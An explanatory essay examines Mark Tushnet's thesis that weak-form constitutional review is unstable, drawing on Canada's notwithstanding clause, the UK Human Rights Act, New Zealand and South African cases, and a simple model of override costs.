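# Is weak-form constitutional review unstable?

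## Weak-form review and the claim that it is unstable

Judicial review of legislation is the power of courts to test laws against a constitution or bill of rights. Under weak-form review, courts have this power, but an ordinary legislature may lawfully displace their reading of the constitution. Canada adopted such a system with its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, New Zealand with its Bill of Rights Act in 1990, and the United Kingdom with its Human Rights Act in 1998.

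The term "weak-form review" comes from the American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet. In *Weak-Form Review*, Tushnet (2019) recalled that he and a fellow scholar, Stephen Gardbaum, had noticed about two decades earlier what seemed a new kind of constitutional design, starting with the Canadian Charter. Gardbaum named it the new Commonwealth model. Tushnet's instability thesis, from 2003, is that weak-form review tends to turn in practice into one of two older arrangements, judicial supremacy or parliamentary sovereignty. Under judicial supremacy, courts have the last word on what the constitution means, by law or in practice. Under parliamentary sovereignty, the legislature may enact any law and no court can effectively resist.

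### The two older models

For most of the twentieth century, constitution drafters had roughly two models to choose from. *New Forms of Judicial Review* (Tushnet 2003) begins with the worry that each raises.

The Westminster model rests on parliamentary sovereignty (Tushnet calls it "parliamentary supremacy") and leaves the most room for democratic self-government. Rights usually still had some defence, because in liberal countries the political culture recognised limits on what a legislature could properly do. When opponents objected that a bill violated those limits, a liberal government would accept the limits and argue that the bill respected them. But the argument took place in Parliament and the press, and a determined majority could end it by voting, so the worry is about rights that a majority chooses to disregard.

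The United States is the main example of strong-form review, in which the courts' reading is final unless the country amends the constitution or the courts change their minds. Tushnet illustrates it with a dispute over religious freedom. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that states could enforce general laws even when those laws incidentally burdened religious practice. Congress disagreed, and in 1993 it used its constitutional power to "enforce" rights against the states to pass a statute requiring them to have strong reasons for such laws. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) the Court held that Congress could enforce only the rights that the Court itself recognised, and that a statute giving the religion clause a wider meaning was an attempt to alter the constitution. One could equally have said that the clause had two reasonable readings and that Congress had supplied the second. Strong-form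 review rules that out, and no justice in the case disputed that the Court's reading was final. The worry about strong-form review is that judges who err or overreach can block policies that an elected majority is entitled to choose, and that the majority has no ordinary means of reply.

### What makes review weak

Under weak-form review, courts can review legislation but do not have the final word. Tushnet (2013), in *The Relation Between Political Constitutionalism and Weak-Form Judicial Review*, writes that a legislature can reject the court's reading of the constitution by "more-or-less ordinary legislation", whereas under strong-form review it would need a constitutional amendment. His book *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* adds the condition that any rejection by the other branches be public.

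"Weak" describes the legal standing of the court's ruling. A court in a weak-form system may find violations as readily as any American court. The difference is in what the legislature can do after a ruling, which varies a good deal from country to country.

New Zealand had the mildest version. As Tushnet described the law in 2003, its Bill of Rights Act directed courts to read statutes consistently with the listed rights where they fairly could, and gave them no further power. This still counts as review because it changes results. For example, a statute might let police search a home whenever an officer sees fit. Its plain words allow every such search, but a court under the interpretive duty may read them as requiring reasonable grounds. The court then enforces a different law from the one the legislature appears to have written. To restore the original meaning, the legislature has to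 pass the statute again in more explicit terms.

British courts have the same interpretive duty, measured against the European Convention on Human Rights. If no compatible reading is possible, they may issue a declaration of incompatibility, a formal statement that the law breaches rights. The law remains in force. A minister may use a fast-track procedure to amend it, but the Act does not require this. Kavanagh (2025), in *Underuse of the Override*, points out that inertia favours Parliament here, since it keeps its law by doing nothing.

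When a Canadian court strikes down a law, the law stays invalid unless the legislature acts. Section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, permits an override, which is a lawful decision to keep or pass a law despite a rights provision or a court's interpretation of it.

Tushnet also counts *Government of South Africa v. Grootboom* (2000) as weak-form review. The South African Constitutional Court found the state's housing policy unconstitutional because it made no provision for people in desperate need. The Court ordered the government to revise the policy but did not order a house for anyone. Tushnet considers this weak because the court can raise or lower its demands as it learns how the plan works. The case fits the definition awkwardly, since the court is revising its own demands. Systems in which a legislature can respond by statute are the clearer test of his thesis.

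Even in those systems, the weak form covers only part of the constitution. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2024), in *Rights as the Domain of Weak-Form Review*, argues that weak-form review is almost unheard of on structural questions, such as which level of government may legislate on a subject. A Canadian court that strikes down a provincial law for intruding on federal powers is exercising strong-form review, so its ruling is not evidence that the weak form has failed.

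### Section 33, step by step

Section 33 entered the Charter as part of a compromise that persuaded reluctant provincial leaders to accept a bill of rights enforced by judges. It has five short subsections, and Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* sets out the text and the case law on it.

To override Charter rights under section 33, the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature must "expressly declare" in a statute that the statute, or part of it, operates notwithstanding particular Charter provisions. A majority must therefore vote for the declaration in public, and a cabinet order is not enough. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that section 33 imposes only a requirement of form. The legislature need not give reasons for the override or say which part of its law might infringe a right, and one general declaration may cover every provision that section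 33 allows it to override. However, the legislature may not backdate the override.

*Ford* shows how broadly a legislature can use an override. In 1982 Quebec repealed all its pre-Charter legislation and re-enacted it in a single act with a standard override clause, which it also added to later laws. The Court accepted the blanket wording and rejected only the clause's retroactive effect.

The declaration can apply to section 2 of the Charter on fundamental freedoms (including religion and expression), sections 7 to 14 on the legal rights of people dealing with the police and the courts, and section 15 on equality. It cannot apply to the democratic rights in sections 3 to 5, the right to move between provinces in section 6 or the language rights in sections 16 to 23. On those matters, the courts' interpretation binds the legislature as firmly as it would in the United States.

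Once the declaration is in force, the law operates as if the named Charter provisions did not apply to it, and a court cannot set the law aside for breaching them. A newer question is whether a court may still declare that the law breaches them. The Supreme Court of Canada divided on this in November 2026, in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). The law firm Torys, in *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), counts four of the seven judges in favour of such judicial declarations, though the Court granted none. The constitutional commentator Jesse Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that those four opinions form a binding holding. The Court has scheduled an appeal from Saskatchewan on the point for March 2027. If it allows judicial declarations, Canadian courts will have something close to the British declaration for laws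 under an override.

The declaration lapses after five years, or sooner if the legislature sets an earlier date. The legislature may then re-enact it for up to five more years, and the text sets no limit on the number of renewals. Kavanagh sees the need to renew as a real constraint, because the government has to assemble a majority again, often after an election.

The law at issue in the 2026 case went through each of these steps. Quebec's secularism statute of June 2019, known as Bill 21, bars public-school teachers, police officers and government lawyers, among others, from wearing religious symbols at work. The province attached an override when it passed the law and, as Torys notes, renewed it in 2024, so the next renewal decision is due in 2029. Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used the power validly. But all seven found one provision invalid to the extent that it required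 members of the provincial legislature to work with their faces uncovered, because that requirement infringed section 3, which cannot be overridden.

Quebec's 2019 override was pre-emptive, meaning that the legislature made it before any court had ruled on the law. A responsive override comes after a court has ruled against the legislature. Section 33 does not mention courts, so its wording permits both kinds. Kavanagh reports that most Canadian constitutional commentators think pre-emptive overrides are improper. Tushnet once argued that only responsive overrides should be lawful, but by 2003 he had changed his mind because he thought a legislature may have good reason to fear a mistaken ruling.

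He had a different complaint about the wording. Because section 33 speaks of a law operating notwithstanding a *right*, a legislature that invokes it seems to admit that it is violating the Charter, when it may sincerely believe that the judges have misread the Charter and that its law respects the right. For Tushnet, the point of weak-form review is to make room for this kind of reasonable disagreement about what a right requires. A legislature uses the same formula whether it disputes the court's reading or accepts that reading and sets the right aside anyway, so a list of overrides does not show which happened.

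### The thesis and its qualifications

Tushnet grants that, in theory, forms of judicial review may lie on a continuum from courts with almost no say over legislation to courts whose say is final. In practice, he argues, institutions "are likely to cluster near the poles" of American strong-form review and traditional parliamentary sovereignty. In his terms, a system escalates towards the first pole when overriding rulings is so damaging to a government that they become final in effect, and degenerates towards the second when governments disregard rulings or courts give way to governments.

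None of this requires a change in the written law. A country could keep its override clause for a century and still have judicial supremacy if using the clause were too politically damaging for any government. The thesis also matters in practice, because drift into either judicial or parliamentary supremacy brings back the worry about that system. Weak-form review was supposed to partly ease both worries, but Tushnet concluded that this promise "may not be fulfilled".

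"Unstable" can mean two things here, and each needs different evidence. The first is that few weak-form systems operate in the middle, between legislative supremacy and strong-form review. The second is that a system that starts in the middle will leave it. Tushnet makes both claims, writing of clusters and also of systems that change over the long run. A country whose legislature had never used its override would support the first claim but not the second, because its system would have worked like strong-form review from the start.

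He hedged the thesis heavily and acknowledged its oddest feature, which is that he gives reasons for the same system to slide in opposite directions. The two sets of reasons cannot both hold for every constitutional question. Perhaps only one of them is right for any given country. He was more interested in the possibility that a single system degenerates on some questions and escalates on others. In a footnote, he even allows that people might call such a system weak-form "on balance", although its review is not weak-form on any single question.

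The outcome also depends on context, especially early events. On one familiar account, American courts have strong-form review because Chief Justice John Marshall successfully claimed the power in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). In Canada, Tushnet suggests, Quebec's blanket use of section 33 discredited the clause and left other legislatures reluctant to use it. In South Africa, the outcome was still undecided when he wrote. The Constitutional Court had just ordered the government to supply nevirapine, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mother to child, at all public health facilities. The government had already abandoned its position by the time of the ruling, so the Court risked little. Later judges might treat the case as a model of forceful review or as an exception.

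Tushnet also wrote that there is "nothing inevitable here", and thought that confident judgment would need more experience with weak-form systems. He did conclude, however, that twenty-one years had been enough to show that Canada's system was much closer to strong-form review than the keenest defenders of section 33 believed. His companion article, *Alternative Forms of Judicial Review* (2003), cautiously concludes that the difficulties of strong-form review "may persist" under the alternatives. The contents page of *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* lists a chapter on the subject whose title includes the word "possible" before instability.

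### What would count against it

A thesis that allows drift in both directions risks fitting any record. Frequent legislative overrides count as degeneration, and rare ones count as escalation. Given the footnote about systems that are weak only "on balance", even moderate use of the override could be explained as a mixture of the two.

The thesis could still be proved wrong, and Tushnet's own article describes what would contradict it. He writes that real dialogue between courts and legislatures requires the legislature to respond to rulings, "but only on occasion". A country would therefore be evidence against him if, over decades, its legislature overrode some rulings and accepted others because the court had persuaded it, while its judges went on saying what they thought the constitution required.

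That test needs a unit of comparison fixed beforehand. A kind of question followed through time, such as police powers or religious dress, is about the right size. A single ruling is too small, because each ruling is either accepted or overridden, so every system would sit at the poles by definition and the thesis would be trivially true. A whole country over forty years is too large, because opposite drifts can cancel out and look like balance. The thesis would be in doubt if legislatures kept overriding some rulings and accepting others within the same field.

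The claim is also hard to test because Tushnet set no date by which the drift should have occurred. A defender can always argue that it needs another decade, although that was easier to say in 2003 than it is after more than forty years of the Charter. Tushnet claimed only that drift is likely, and there are few weak-form systems, so one durable middle case would weaken the claim without refuting it.

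The argument also has a gap. Tushnet explains how weak-form review might turn into either strong-form review or parliamentary supremacy, but a system is unstable only if small departures from it tend to grow. To establish that, he would have to show that each override makes the next one easier, or that each year without one makes the next harder. He hints at such an account in his remarks on early experience but doesn't develop it. If overriding can remain moderately difficult, weak-form review may be stable.

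For any country, then, the obvious place to begin is how often its legislatures override. By Kavanagh's count, Canadian provinces had done so successfully 19 times in almost four decades, 16 of them in Quebec, and the federal Parliament never had. British governments had introduced only four bills in 25 years without being able to state that they were compatible with rights, and Parliament had complied with nearly every declaration of incompatibility. These figures look like escalation, but they need to be compared with the number of adverse rulings that a legislature could have overridden. Pre-emptive overrides should be left out of that comparison because they do not respond to a ruling. In 2003 Tushnet regarded the significant Canadian uses as pre-emptive.

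Low use of overrides is also ambiguous, because legislatures may comply with rulings they disagree with. A legislature may leave a ruling alone because it has come to agree with it, or because it disagrees but would lose too much in votes, reputation, party unity and legislative time by overriding it. Kavanagh proposes another explanation, that legislatures comply out of comity, the duty of each branch of government to respect and support the proper work of the others. We can't distinguish these explanations by counting overrides. We can look at what ministers said at the time, whether a government drafted an override and then dropped it, and how much of its original policy it gave up in the replacement law. The difference should be clearest when an override becomes popular. A government held back only by the political losses should then use it, while one held back by comity should still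 hesitate.

The conduct of the courts is also evidence. Weak-form review is supposed to spare judges the need to back down, because a legislature that dislikes a ruling can lawfully displace it and leave the judges' view on the record. If judges instead uphold a law that their earlier reasoning would have condemned, and explain that the new case is different, the legislature has got its way without using the override, and counting overrides will not reveal this. Retreat is hard to tell from persuasion, since a court may also change its mind because the legislature made a better case the second time. The best evidence usually comes from comparing the reasons given in the two judgments.

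## The case that weak-form review becomes judicial supremacy

The argument that weak-form review becomes judicial supremacy starts from the claim that governments often leave rulings alone because an override would be too politically damaging, not because they agree. Tushnet set out most of this argument in 2003 and extended it in an essay for the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law (2004). Other scholars criticized section 33's wording and described how Quebec's early overrides damaged the clause's reputation.

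### Veto points and the legislative agenda

Defenders of Canada's system argue that legislatures endorse the rulings they leave standing, so elected representatives still take responsibility for what the Charter means. Tushnet replies that inaction is poor evidence of agreement, since in most legislatures a minority can prevent action at what political scientists call veto points. In the United States, a congressional committee can hold a bill back, a large minority of senators can block most legislation, and the President can refuse to sign what Congress passes. A bill to reverse a ruling could therefore fail despite having majority support.

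Even a prime minister with a parliamentary majority has reason not to force a bill through. A governing party is usually a coalition of factions, and a leader who uses party discipline to make reluctant members support one bill will find it harder to assemble a majority for the next. Tushnet's example is a Canadian federal abortion bill, which failed on a tied vote after the government let its members vote as they wished.

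Even a united party has limited parliamentary time. A bill to restore a law that a court has struck down takes time from other bills, so, as Tushnet puts it, "something falls off the bottom of the agenda". The dropped bill may have nothing to do with rights, so outsiders will rarely connect it with the ruling.

A government that won't give up another bill to override a court arguably doesn't care enough about the constitutional question. Tushnet anticipates this objection and replies that the court has then imposed its reading of a right because the government wanted something in an unrelated field, not because the court persuaded anyone. That is fair, but governments face the same choice whatever the subject of a bill. A government that drops a farming bill for lack of time still has authority over farming. The need to give up other bills supports escalation to judicial supremacy only to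 the extent that an override takes more time and goodwill than an ordinary bill of similar importance.

The effect of veto points also depends on who has to act after a ruling. When a Canadian court strikes down a law, it stays invalid until a legislative majority acts, so every obstacle in the legislature helps preserve the ruling. A British declaration of incompatibility leaves the law in force, so the same obstacles help those who want to keep the law. If obstruction and lack of time were the main reasons for compliance, British governments should have left many declarations unanswered, but they have acted on nearly all of them. Veto points may explain part of the Canadian record, but the British record needs another explanation.

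Tushnet also uses a New Zealand example, *Baigent's Case* (1994), to show how hard it is to tell agreement from resignation. Police searched the wrong house under a warrant based on false information and kept searching after they learned of the mistake. A statute protected the officers from ordinary claims for damages, and the Bill of Rights Act provided no remedy. By four votes to one, the Court of Appeal created a new public-law claim that the statutory immunity did not cover. The Government asked the Law Commission whether Parliament should respond. The Commission endorsed the Court's analysis and advised against legislation. The Government accepted the advice.

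The Government may have agreed with the ruling or merely put up with it. Tushnet notes that New Zealanders could already take complaints to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, so ministers may have thought resistance pointless. His impression, however, is that the Government came close to accepting the decision as appropriate. The example shows that a government's silence is ambiguous, but on Tushnet's reading this Government was closer to being persuaded than to giving in.

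### What a rewritten law loses

Legislatures often respond to a ruling by revising the statute instead of using an override. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg argued that governments can achieve most of their aims this way while restricting rights less. Tushnet thinks Hogg understates what governments lose.

Tushnet imagines a statute that lets investigators search for evidence of terrorism on fairly slight grounds. A court finds the standard too low, and the legislature raises it. Even if investigators still get permission for every search they request, they now spend extra hours collecting evidence for each application, which leaves less time for other investigations. Some searches never take place because nobody had time to prepare the applications. His general point is that the new statute has to implement the court's decision through rules, and rules always cover some cases in which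 the danger they guard against is absent.

This is right as a point about policy, but it is weaker evidence that rulings are final. Review that never changed what governments could do would protect nobody, and the designers of weak-form systems wanted some change. The loss also gives the legislature a reason to override, because the further the revised law falls short, the more a government gains by restoring the original. The government will accept the weaker law if overriding would harm it more than the shortfall does.

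In *Judicial Power and the Charter*, the political scientist Christopher Manfredi gives a reason to expect that a legislature rewriting a law after a court strikes it down will get much less than it wanted. The Charter's first section permits "reasonable limits" on rights, and a government can defend its new law as such a limit, but the courts decide what is reasonable. A legislature that wants the new law to survive will therefore stay as close as possible to the judges' preferred policy. It could hold out for more if it could credibly threaten to override the courts, but Manfredi thinks politics has largely removed that threat. In his view, legislatures can at most adjust the balance between rights and other interests, and have lost most of their authority to say what the rights mean.

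Courts can also change a law without striking it down. If judges read a statute narrowly to protect a right, a legislature that disagrees has to pass it again, and Tushnet imagines a new clause reading "And we really mean it!" He thinks legislatures are unlikely to do this, and in some cases they may not even notice a conflict. He cites a 2003 British case about a woman whose asylum claim the Home Secretary had refused. Under the regulations, her income support ended when officials recorded the refusal, but they did not tell her for another four or five months. One judge in the House of Lords thought the plain words of the regulations decided the case. The others held that officials had not properly recorded the refusal until they notified her. Tushnet finds the result easy to defend, since the government's procedure was hard to justify. He worries more about cases in which judges and ministers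 reasonably disagree about what fairness requires. If the court presents its decision as interpretation, people may not notice the disagreement, and so nobody asks whether the legislature should have the last word.

### What the wording makes a legislature admit

Tushnet credits Jeffrey Goldsworthy, an Australian constitutional theorist, with pointing out that section 33 is unfortunately worded. A legislature that invokes it appears to concede that it is violating the Charter, even when it disputes the courts' reading. Tushnet finds it easy to imagine that passing a law notwithstanding a violation of the Charter is politically harder than passing one notwithstanding the judges' opinion of what the Charter means.

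Waldron makes the same criticism. As Kavanagh reports, he distinguishes "rights-misgivings" (doubts about rights themselves) from "rights-disagreements" (differences over what rights require). Section 33 makes a legislature that disagrees about what rights require look as if it doubts rights themselves, and few politicians want that reputation. Manfredi regards common talk of legislatures "overriding rights" as evidence that the Court has already won exclusive authority to define those rights.

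In the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law, Tushnet connects the wording to what people believe about rights. If most citizens think that questions about rights have correct answers and that judges are much better than legislators at finding them, an override will look like a decision to do wrong, and legislators will hardly ever attempt one. He concludes that weak-form review can last only if people accept that a right can have several reasonable readings and if the courts' advantage in interpreting it is modest. He doubts that the first condition can ever hold, because he thinks most lawyers and most other people believe in right answers.

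This seems too pessimistic. A person can believe that a question about free speech has one correct answer and that the judges got it wrong. That person would see an override as correcting an error and would find no shame in it. Confidence in judges is the belief that matters, and it can vary by subject and fall after an unpopular ruling. Tushnet's first condition therefore matters less than his second.

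Better drafting would be difficult. A clause that let a legislature displace a *judicial interpretation* would describe the disagreement accurately, but Tushnet acknowledges that a legislature could not easily use it before a court had ruled. He suggests that British judges could help by declaring a statute incompatible "in my view" instead of flatly saying that it violates rights. The British record also suggests that wording can't fully explain why legislatures defer to courts. Parliament can keep a law after an adverse ruling without declaring anything, yet it almost always changes the law. Kavanagh reports that many scholars in Britain think politicians comply because they fear being branded as violators of human rights, a fear that would not depend on section 33's wording. She doubts this, because British politicians who defy a court over prisoners or immigrants may win praise for it.

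### Quebec, 1982 to 1989

Quebec was the only province that had not agreed to the constitutional settlement that included the Charter, and its Parti Québécois government wanted it to become a sovereign state. On 23 June 1982, nine weeks after the Charter took effect, the provincial legislature passed Bill 62, which contained the blanket override. Stephanopoulos (2005), in *The Case for the Legislative Override*, records that the government went on adding the clause to each new law until the Quebec Liberals took power in 1985. Observers took this as a protest against the whole Charter, as the government was not responding to a court ruling or protecting a particular policy.

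The Quebec Court of Appeal ruled in 1985 that the blanket clause was invalid. It reasoned that, because the freedoms at stake were so important, a legislature had to state expressly which of them it was setting aside, to make the effect plain to the public. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Ford v. Quebec* on 15 December 1988 and required only that the legislature use the correct form. Webber, a constitutional scholar, counts fourteen paragraphs on section 33 in the judgment, and they were still the Court's only authoritative ruling on the section when he wrote. Shortly after *Ford* made an override legally easy, it became politically difficult.

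The same judgment struck down Quebec's rule that shops could use only French on their commercial signs. The Court accepted that the province could protect its French-speaking character, but held that it had not justified excluding every other language. Within a week, Quebec's Liberal premier, Robert Bourassa, responded with Bill 178, which required French alone on outdoor signs but allowed other languages inside shops. The bill included an override to protect the rule from the Charter. Bourassa thought the bill gave enough weight to the rights of the English-speaking minority.

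Quebec's French-speaking majority welcomed the law, but three English-speaking ministers resigned from Bourassa's cabinet. The premier of Manitoba withdrew his province's resolution to ratify the Meech Lake Accord, a package of constitutional amendments intended to win Quebec's consent to the 1982 settlement, and the Accord never recovered. In April 1989 the Prime Minister, Brian Mulroney, told the House of Commons that section 33 was "that major fatal flaw of 1981". Bourassa had kept most of his sign law but lost a constitutional agreement that his province had sought. The loss is an unusually visible example of Tushnet's agenda cost.

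Quebec let the override on signs expire in 1993, after one five-year term, and replaced it with a law that required French to be predominant on outdoor signs but not exclusive. This was close to what the Court had indicated it would accept.

Scholars disagree about which of Quebec's actions discredited section 33. Tushnet blames the blanket override of 1982, as do many of the Canadian commentators whom Kavanagh surveys. Manfredi dates the decisive damage to December 1988. The Library of Parliament's background paper, *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter*, also describes the controversy as intensifying with that month's rulings and Bill 178.

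The later date fits events better. In 1986 Saskatchewan used an override to order striking government employees back to work, two years after the province's Court of Appeal had struck down a similar law about dairy workers. Evidently the blanket override had not made the clause politically unusable. Manfredi also thinks that the Supreme Court took the clause seriously as late as January 1988, when it struck down the federal abortion law on narrow grounds. Chief Justice Dickson based his opinion on flaws in the law's administration and did not explore the wider meaning of liberty. Manfredi suggests that this approach left Parliament several ways to respond without an override, at a time when the Court could not be sure of winning a direct confrontation. He offers this only as a plausible explanation for the Court's restraint, which might equally have been ordinary judicial caution.

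The date matters because the two overrides were so different. The first was indiscriminate, and people could object to it while still approving of section 33. The second, Bill 178, was close to what the theory of weak-form review recommends, because the legislature openly disagreed with a court ruling and passed a law that gave some ground. Tushnet's 2003 article does not discuss it. If the public rejected even a considered reply to a judgment, a bad start cannot fully explain the difficulty. However, language was among the most bitter subjects in Canadian politics, and much of the anger may have been about the sign law itself.

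The clause's reputation also discouraged its use in other provinces. In March 1998 the Alberta government introduced a bill to compensate people whom the province had sterilised under its former eugenics laws. The bill barred them from suing for more and invoked the override to protect that bar. Manfredi points out that workers' compensation schemes also prevent people from suing, so the bar was not unusual in law. The government withdrew the bill after one day. The premier, Ralph Klein, said it had become clear that individual Canadians regarded the Charter as paramount. Because he was referring to voters' views, the episode is good evidence that using the override is politically damaging, though no government would want to seem to mistreat these victims in any case. A month later the Supreme Court held that Alberta's human rights statute must protect people from discrimination based on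 sexual orientation, and the government rejected using the override.

Manfredi calls it a historical accident that Canadians encountered an override they found objectionable before they encountered a Charter ruling they disliked as much. This may well explain why the clause fell out of favour, but it gives little support to a general thesis about weak-form review. If Canada's experience depended on an accident, a country with a different first decade might have developed a different habit. Manfredi's explanation also implies that a sufficiently unpopular ruling could restore the clause's reputation.

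### The influence of Strasbourg

In Britain some of the pressure to comply with a declaration of incompatibility comes from outside the country. If Parliament leaves the law unchanged, the person who won the declaration can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. A confident government might take that risk, because the British judges have in effect only predicted how the Strasbourg court will read the European Convention, and the government may think they are wrong.

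Tushnet argues that the declaration can make the prediction come true. The European Court allows each country a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference to national views about what local circumstances require. A government defending its law would normally rely on this. After a declaration, though, the European judges are presented with opposite views from two British institutions, and Tushnet expects them to trust the British judges more than the ministers. Kavanagh also thinks a ruling against the government is highly likely at that point.

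The mechanism could also work in the government's favour. Kavanagh mentions a law on political campaigning that a British government introduced without being able to state that it was compatible with Convention rights. The British courts later upheld it, and so did the European Court of Human Rights. One would expect the second ruling if the European Court gives weight to national judges, but one case cannot show that it does, since it may have reached the same view independently.

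Where the mechanism works, it moves the final say from Parliament to an international court, but only partly. A Strasbourg judgment creates a duty under international law but does not repeal a British statute, so Parliament could keep the statute and accept the breach. The Convention also lets governments suspend some obligations in narrow circumstances, as the Blair government did for its 2001 anti-terrorism law. Canada is not subject to a comparable court, so the argument cannot explain why rulings have stood there.

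### How open-ended orders harden

The South African decision in *Grootboom* let the government design its own housing policy, subject to a general requirement to help people in desperate need. Tushnet argues that such an order may not stay general. In his scenario, the plaintiffs return to court and complain that the plan is inadequate, and the judges demand improvements. Further defects appear when officials carry out the improved plan, and the judges issue more specific orders.

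American school desegregation followed this course. In 1955 the Supreme Court told lower courts to supervise local plans for desegregation "with all deliberate speed". School boards proposed to integrate one grade a year, or to let pupils choose their schools, and judges at first accepted most of these plans. Schools remained as identifiable by race as before, and the plaintiffs returned to court. In 1968 the Supreme Court demanded plans that would work immediately, and lower courts began to specify in great detail how schools should operate. Tushnet argues that judges become more precise because specific instructions make it easier to check whether a resistant institution is complying, and because an incompetent institution may need to be told exactly what to do. By the end, judges were controlling the schools as closely as any strong-form court would.

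The example has a serious limitation as evidence about weak-form review, because American school boards could not lawfully displace the courts' reading of the constitution. South Africa's legislature has no ordinary power to do so either. In a country with an override, a legislature that found the court's demands intolerable could end them, so the judges would have to consider how far they could go. The American courts also did not keep tightening their demands indefinitely. In *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1995), the Supreme Court substantially limited lower courts' power to order large-scale changes of this kind.

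### When a costly override makes a ruling final

Most of these mechanisms make rulings harder to override, and Tushnet infers that rulings may therefore become final. An example with invented numbers shows when this inference holds.

Suppose that policy on police searches can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more freedom for the police. The legislature wants 70 and the court wants 30. The court rules first. The legislature can then accept the ruling, or override it and get 70 but suffer a penalty. We measure the penalty in the same points, so a penalty of 20 is as bad for the legislature as a policy 20 points away from the one it wants. Assume the court knows the penalty and wants to avoid an override.

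If an override costs 20, the legislature will accept any ruling down to 50. It would override a ruling of 45, which is 25 points below the 70 it wants. The court therefore imposes 50. In general, the court can impose 70 minus the override cost, but it will not go below 30, the policy it wants.

| Override cost | Resulting policy | How much of the dispute the court wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | None |
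| 10 | 60 | A quarter |
| 20 | 50 | Half |
| 30 | 40 | Three quarters |
| 40 or more | 30 | All |

The ruling is fully final only in the bottom row. At a cost of 20, the legislature never uses the override, but having it available still moves the result 20 points towards the legislature. A ruling that is costly to override is therefore final only if the cost is at least as large as the disagreement.

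Whether a ruling is final also depends on how far apart the court and the legislature are on the issue. If the court had wanted 55 instead of 30, an override cost of 20 would have been enough to make its ruling final, because the two sides would have been only 15 points apart. A country with moderate override costs may therefore have something like judicial supremacy on small disagreements, while the legislature can still contest large ones. That would be a much less troubling form of escalation, since the main worry about strong-form review is that judges will block something a majority strongly wants.

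No row of the table contains an override, because the court never goes far enough to provoke one. A record without overrides could therefore come from a court that wins everything or from one that wins nothing. If the judges instead ignore the threat of an override and say what they think, the court rules 30 every time, and at a cost of 20 the legislature overrides it and gets 70. With such judges, we would expect occasional overrides on the questions that divide the court and the legislature most. Bill 178 roughly fits this pattern, since the sign law mattered a great deal in Quebec and the government suffered heavily for keeping most of it.

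In the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law, Tushnet argues that the effect of weak-form review depends on the political burden of overriding a court. When the burden is small, weak-form review changes the order of a government's priorities. When it is large, weak-form review becomes strong-form review. He suspects the burden is usually large, but offers little evidence beyond the rarity of overrides, which the example shows to be weak evidence. He also observes that the legal difference between the two kinds of review is one of degree. A constitution that a simple majority could amend would in effect have weak-form review, and each additional requirement, such as a two-thirds vote, moves it towards the strong form. A large enough political burden can have the same effect as a supermajority rule.

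The example gives some support to the idea that weak-form systems tend to end up close to judicial supremacy. Every cost of 40 or more produces the same result, whereas the legislature gets everything it wants only when the cost is zero. If costs are usually substantial, many rulings will be final. But the example gives no reason for the cost to rise over time, and a constant cost of 20 would produce a constant compromise. A drift towards judicial supremacy would require disuse to raise the cost of the next override. Manfredi saw signs of this in Canada, where he thought a convention was forming that no legislature should ever invoke section 33. Kavanagh, writing two decades later, describes a sense that the political costs have fallen sharply in parts of the country, mainly for conservative governments. If that is right, years of disuse did not make the high cost permanent.

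## The case that weak-form review becomes parliamentary sovereignty

If overriding court rulings becomes easy enough, a legislature can disregard the courts whenever it likes, and the country is back to parliamentary sovereignty, though with a bill of rights. Tushnet thought that American scholars, who are used to final rulings, would be quick to suspect that weak-form review was never more than this. He described several ways a working system could turn into parliamentary sovereignty, most of which don't require the legislature to override anything.

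### A government that had already made up its mind

Under the Human Rights Act, a British minister who introduces a bill must state either that it is compatible with Convention rights or that he or she cannot say so. Suppose the minister says it is compatible, Parliament passes it, and a court later issues a declaration of incompatibility. The minister may then use the fast-track procedure to amend the law, but Tushnet asks why the minister should, since the government has already considered the question and reached a different answer. The Act does not make the judges' answer binding, so a government that still believes in the law can say so and keep enforcing it.

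A single refusal of this kind is not a failure, since weak-form review is meant to let a legislature disagree with judges about what a right requires. A government that answers the court's reasons and keeps its law has taken the court seriously. But the minister's original statement cannot serve as that answer, because the minister made it before any court had heard from the people the law affects. If governments only ever pointed back to their original statements, British judges would have little more than a power to comment.

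British governments have acted on nearly every declaration, so they have rarely taken this route, although the Act permits it. The route still matters because a government could stop complying without amending the Act.

### Compliance on paper

The plaintiffs in *Grootboom* left living conditions described in the case record as "appalling" and moved onto land that the government had set aside for subsidised housing but had not yet built on. The authorities evicted them, and they sued under the South African constitution's guarantee of access to adequate housing. They won, but the Constitutional Court ordered the government only to add to its housing policy a component for people in desperate need, and acknowledged that the plaintiffs themselves might gain nothing from the change.

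The order, read literally, requires a plan. Tushnet points out that the government could comply fully by writing one it did not intend to carry out, and he compares such plans to the Soviet five-year plans. He also cites the Supreme Court of India, which has announced a wide range of rights while operating, in one observer's words, "in almost metaphysical isolation from social reality".

The plaintiffs can go back to court, so a paper plan works only if the judges accept it. Because a court may lower its demands as it learns more, judges can find it hard to know when to accept a plan. In Tushnet's example, a government promises permanent homes, discovers that it cannot buy land at a reasonable price, and proposes temporary shelters instead. A court could sensibly agree to that, but a government that had made no effort could offer the same explanation. The judges would need good evidence about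 land and budgets to tell the difference. Tushnet did not claim that South Africa's government had done this, only that the order left room for it.

### A court that declares success

Tushnet thought it more likely that a government would comply in name only and that the court would then declare success and withdraw. His example is the litigation over housing for the poor in New Jersey. The state's Supreme Court held that towns had a constitutional obligation to take their "fair share" of such housing, but it left local and state legislatures to propose ways of calculating the shares. Many suburbs resisted strenuously. After a long series of exchanges, the court said it was satisfied with what the legislatures had done, although Tushnet wrote in 2003 that the supply of low-income housing was much the same as before the court got involved.

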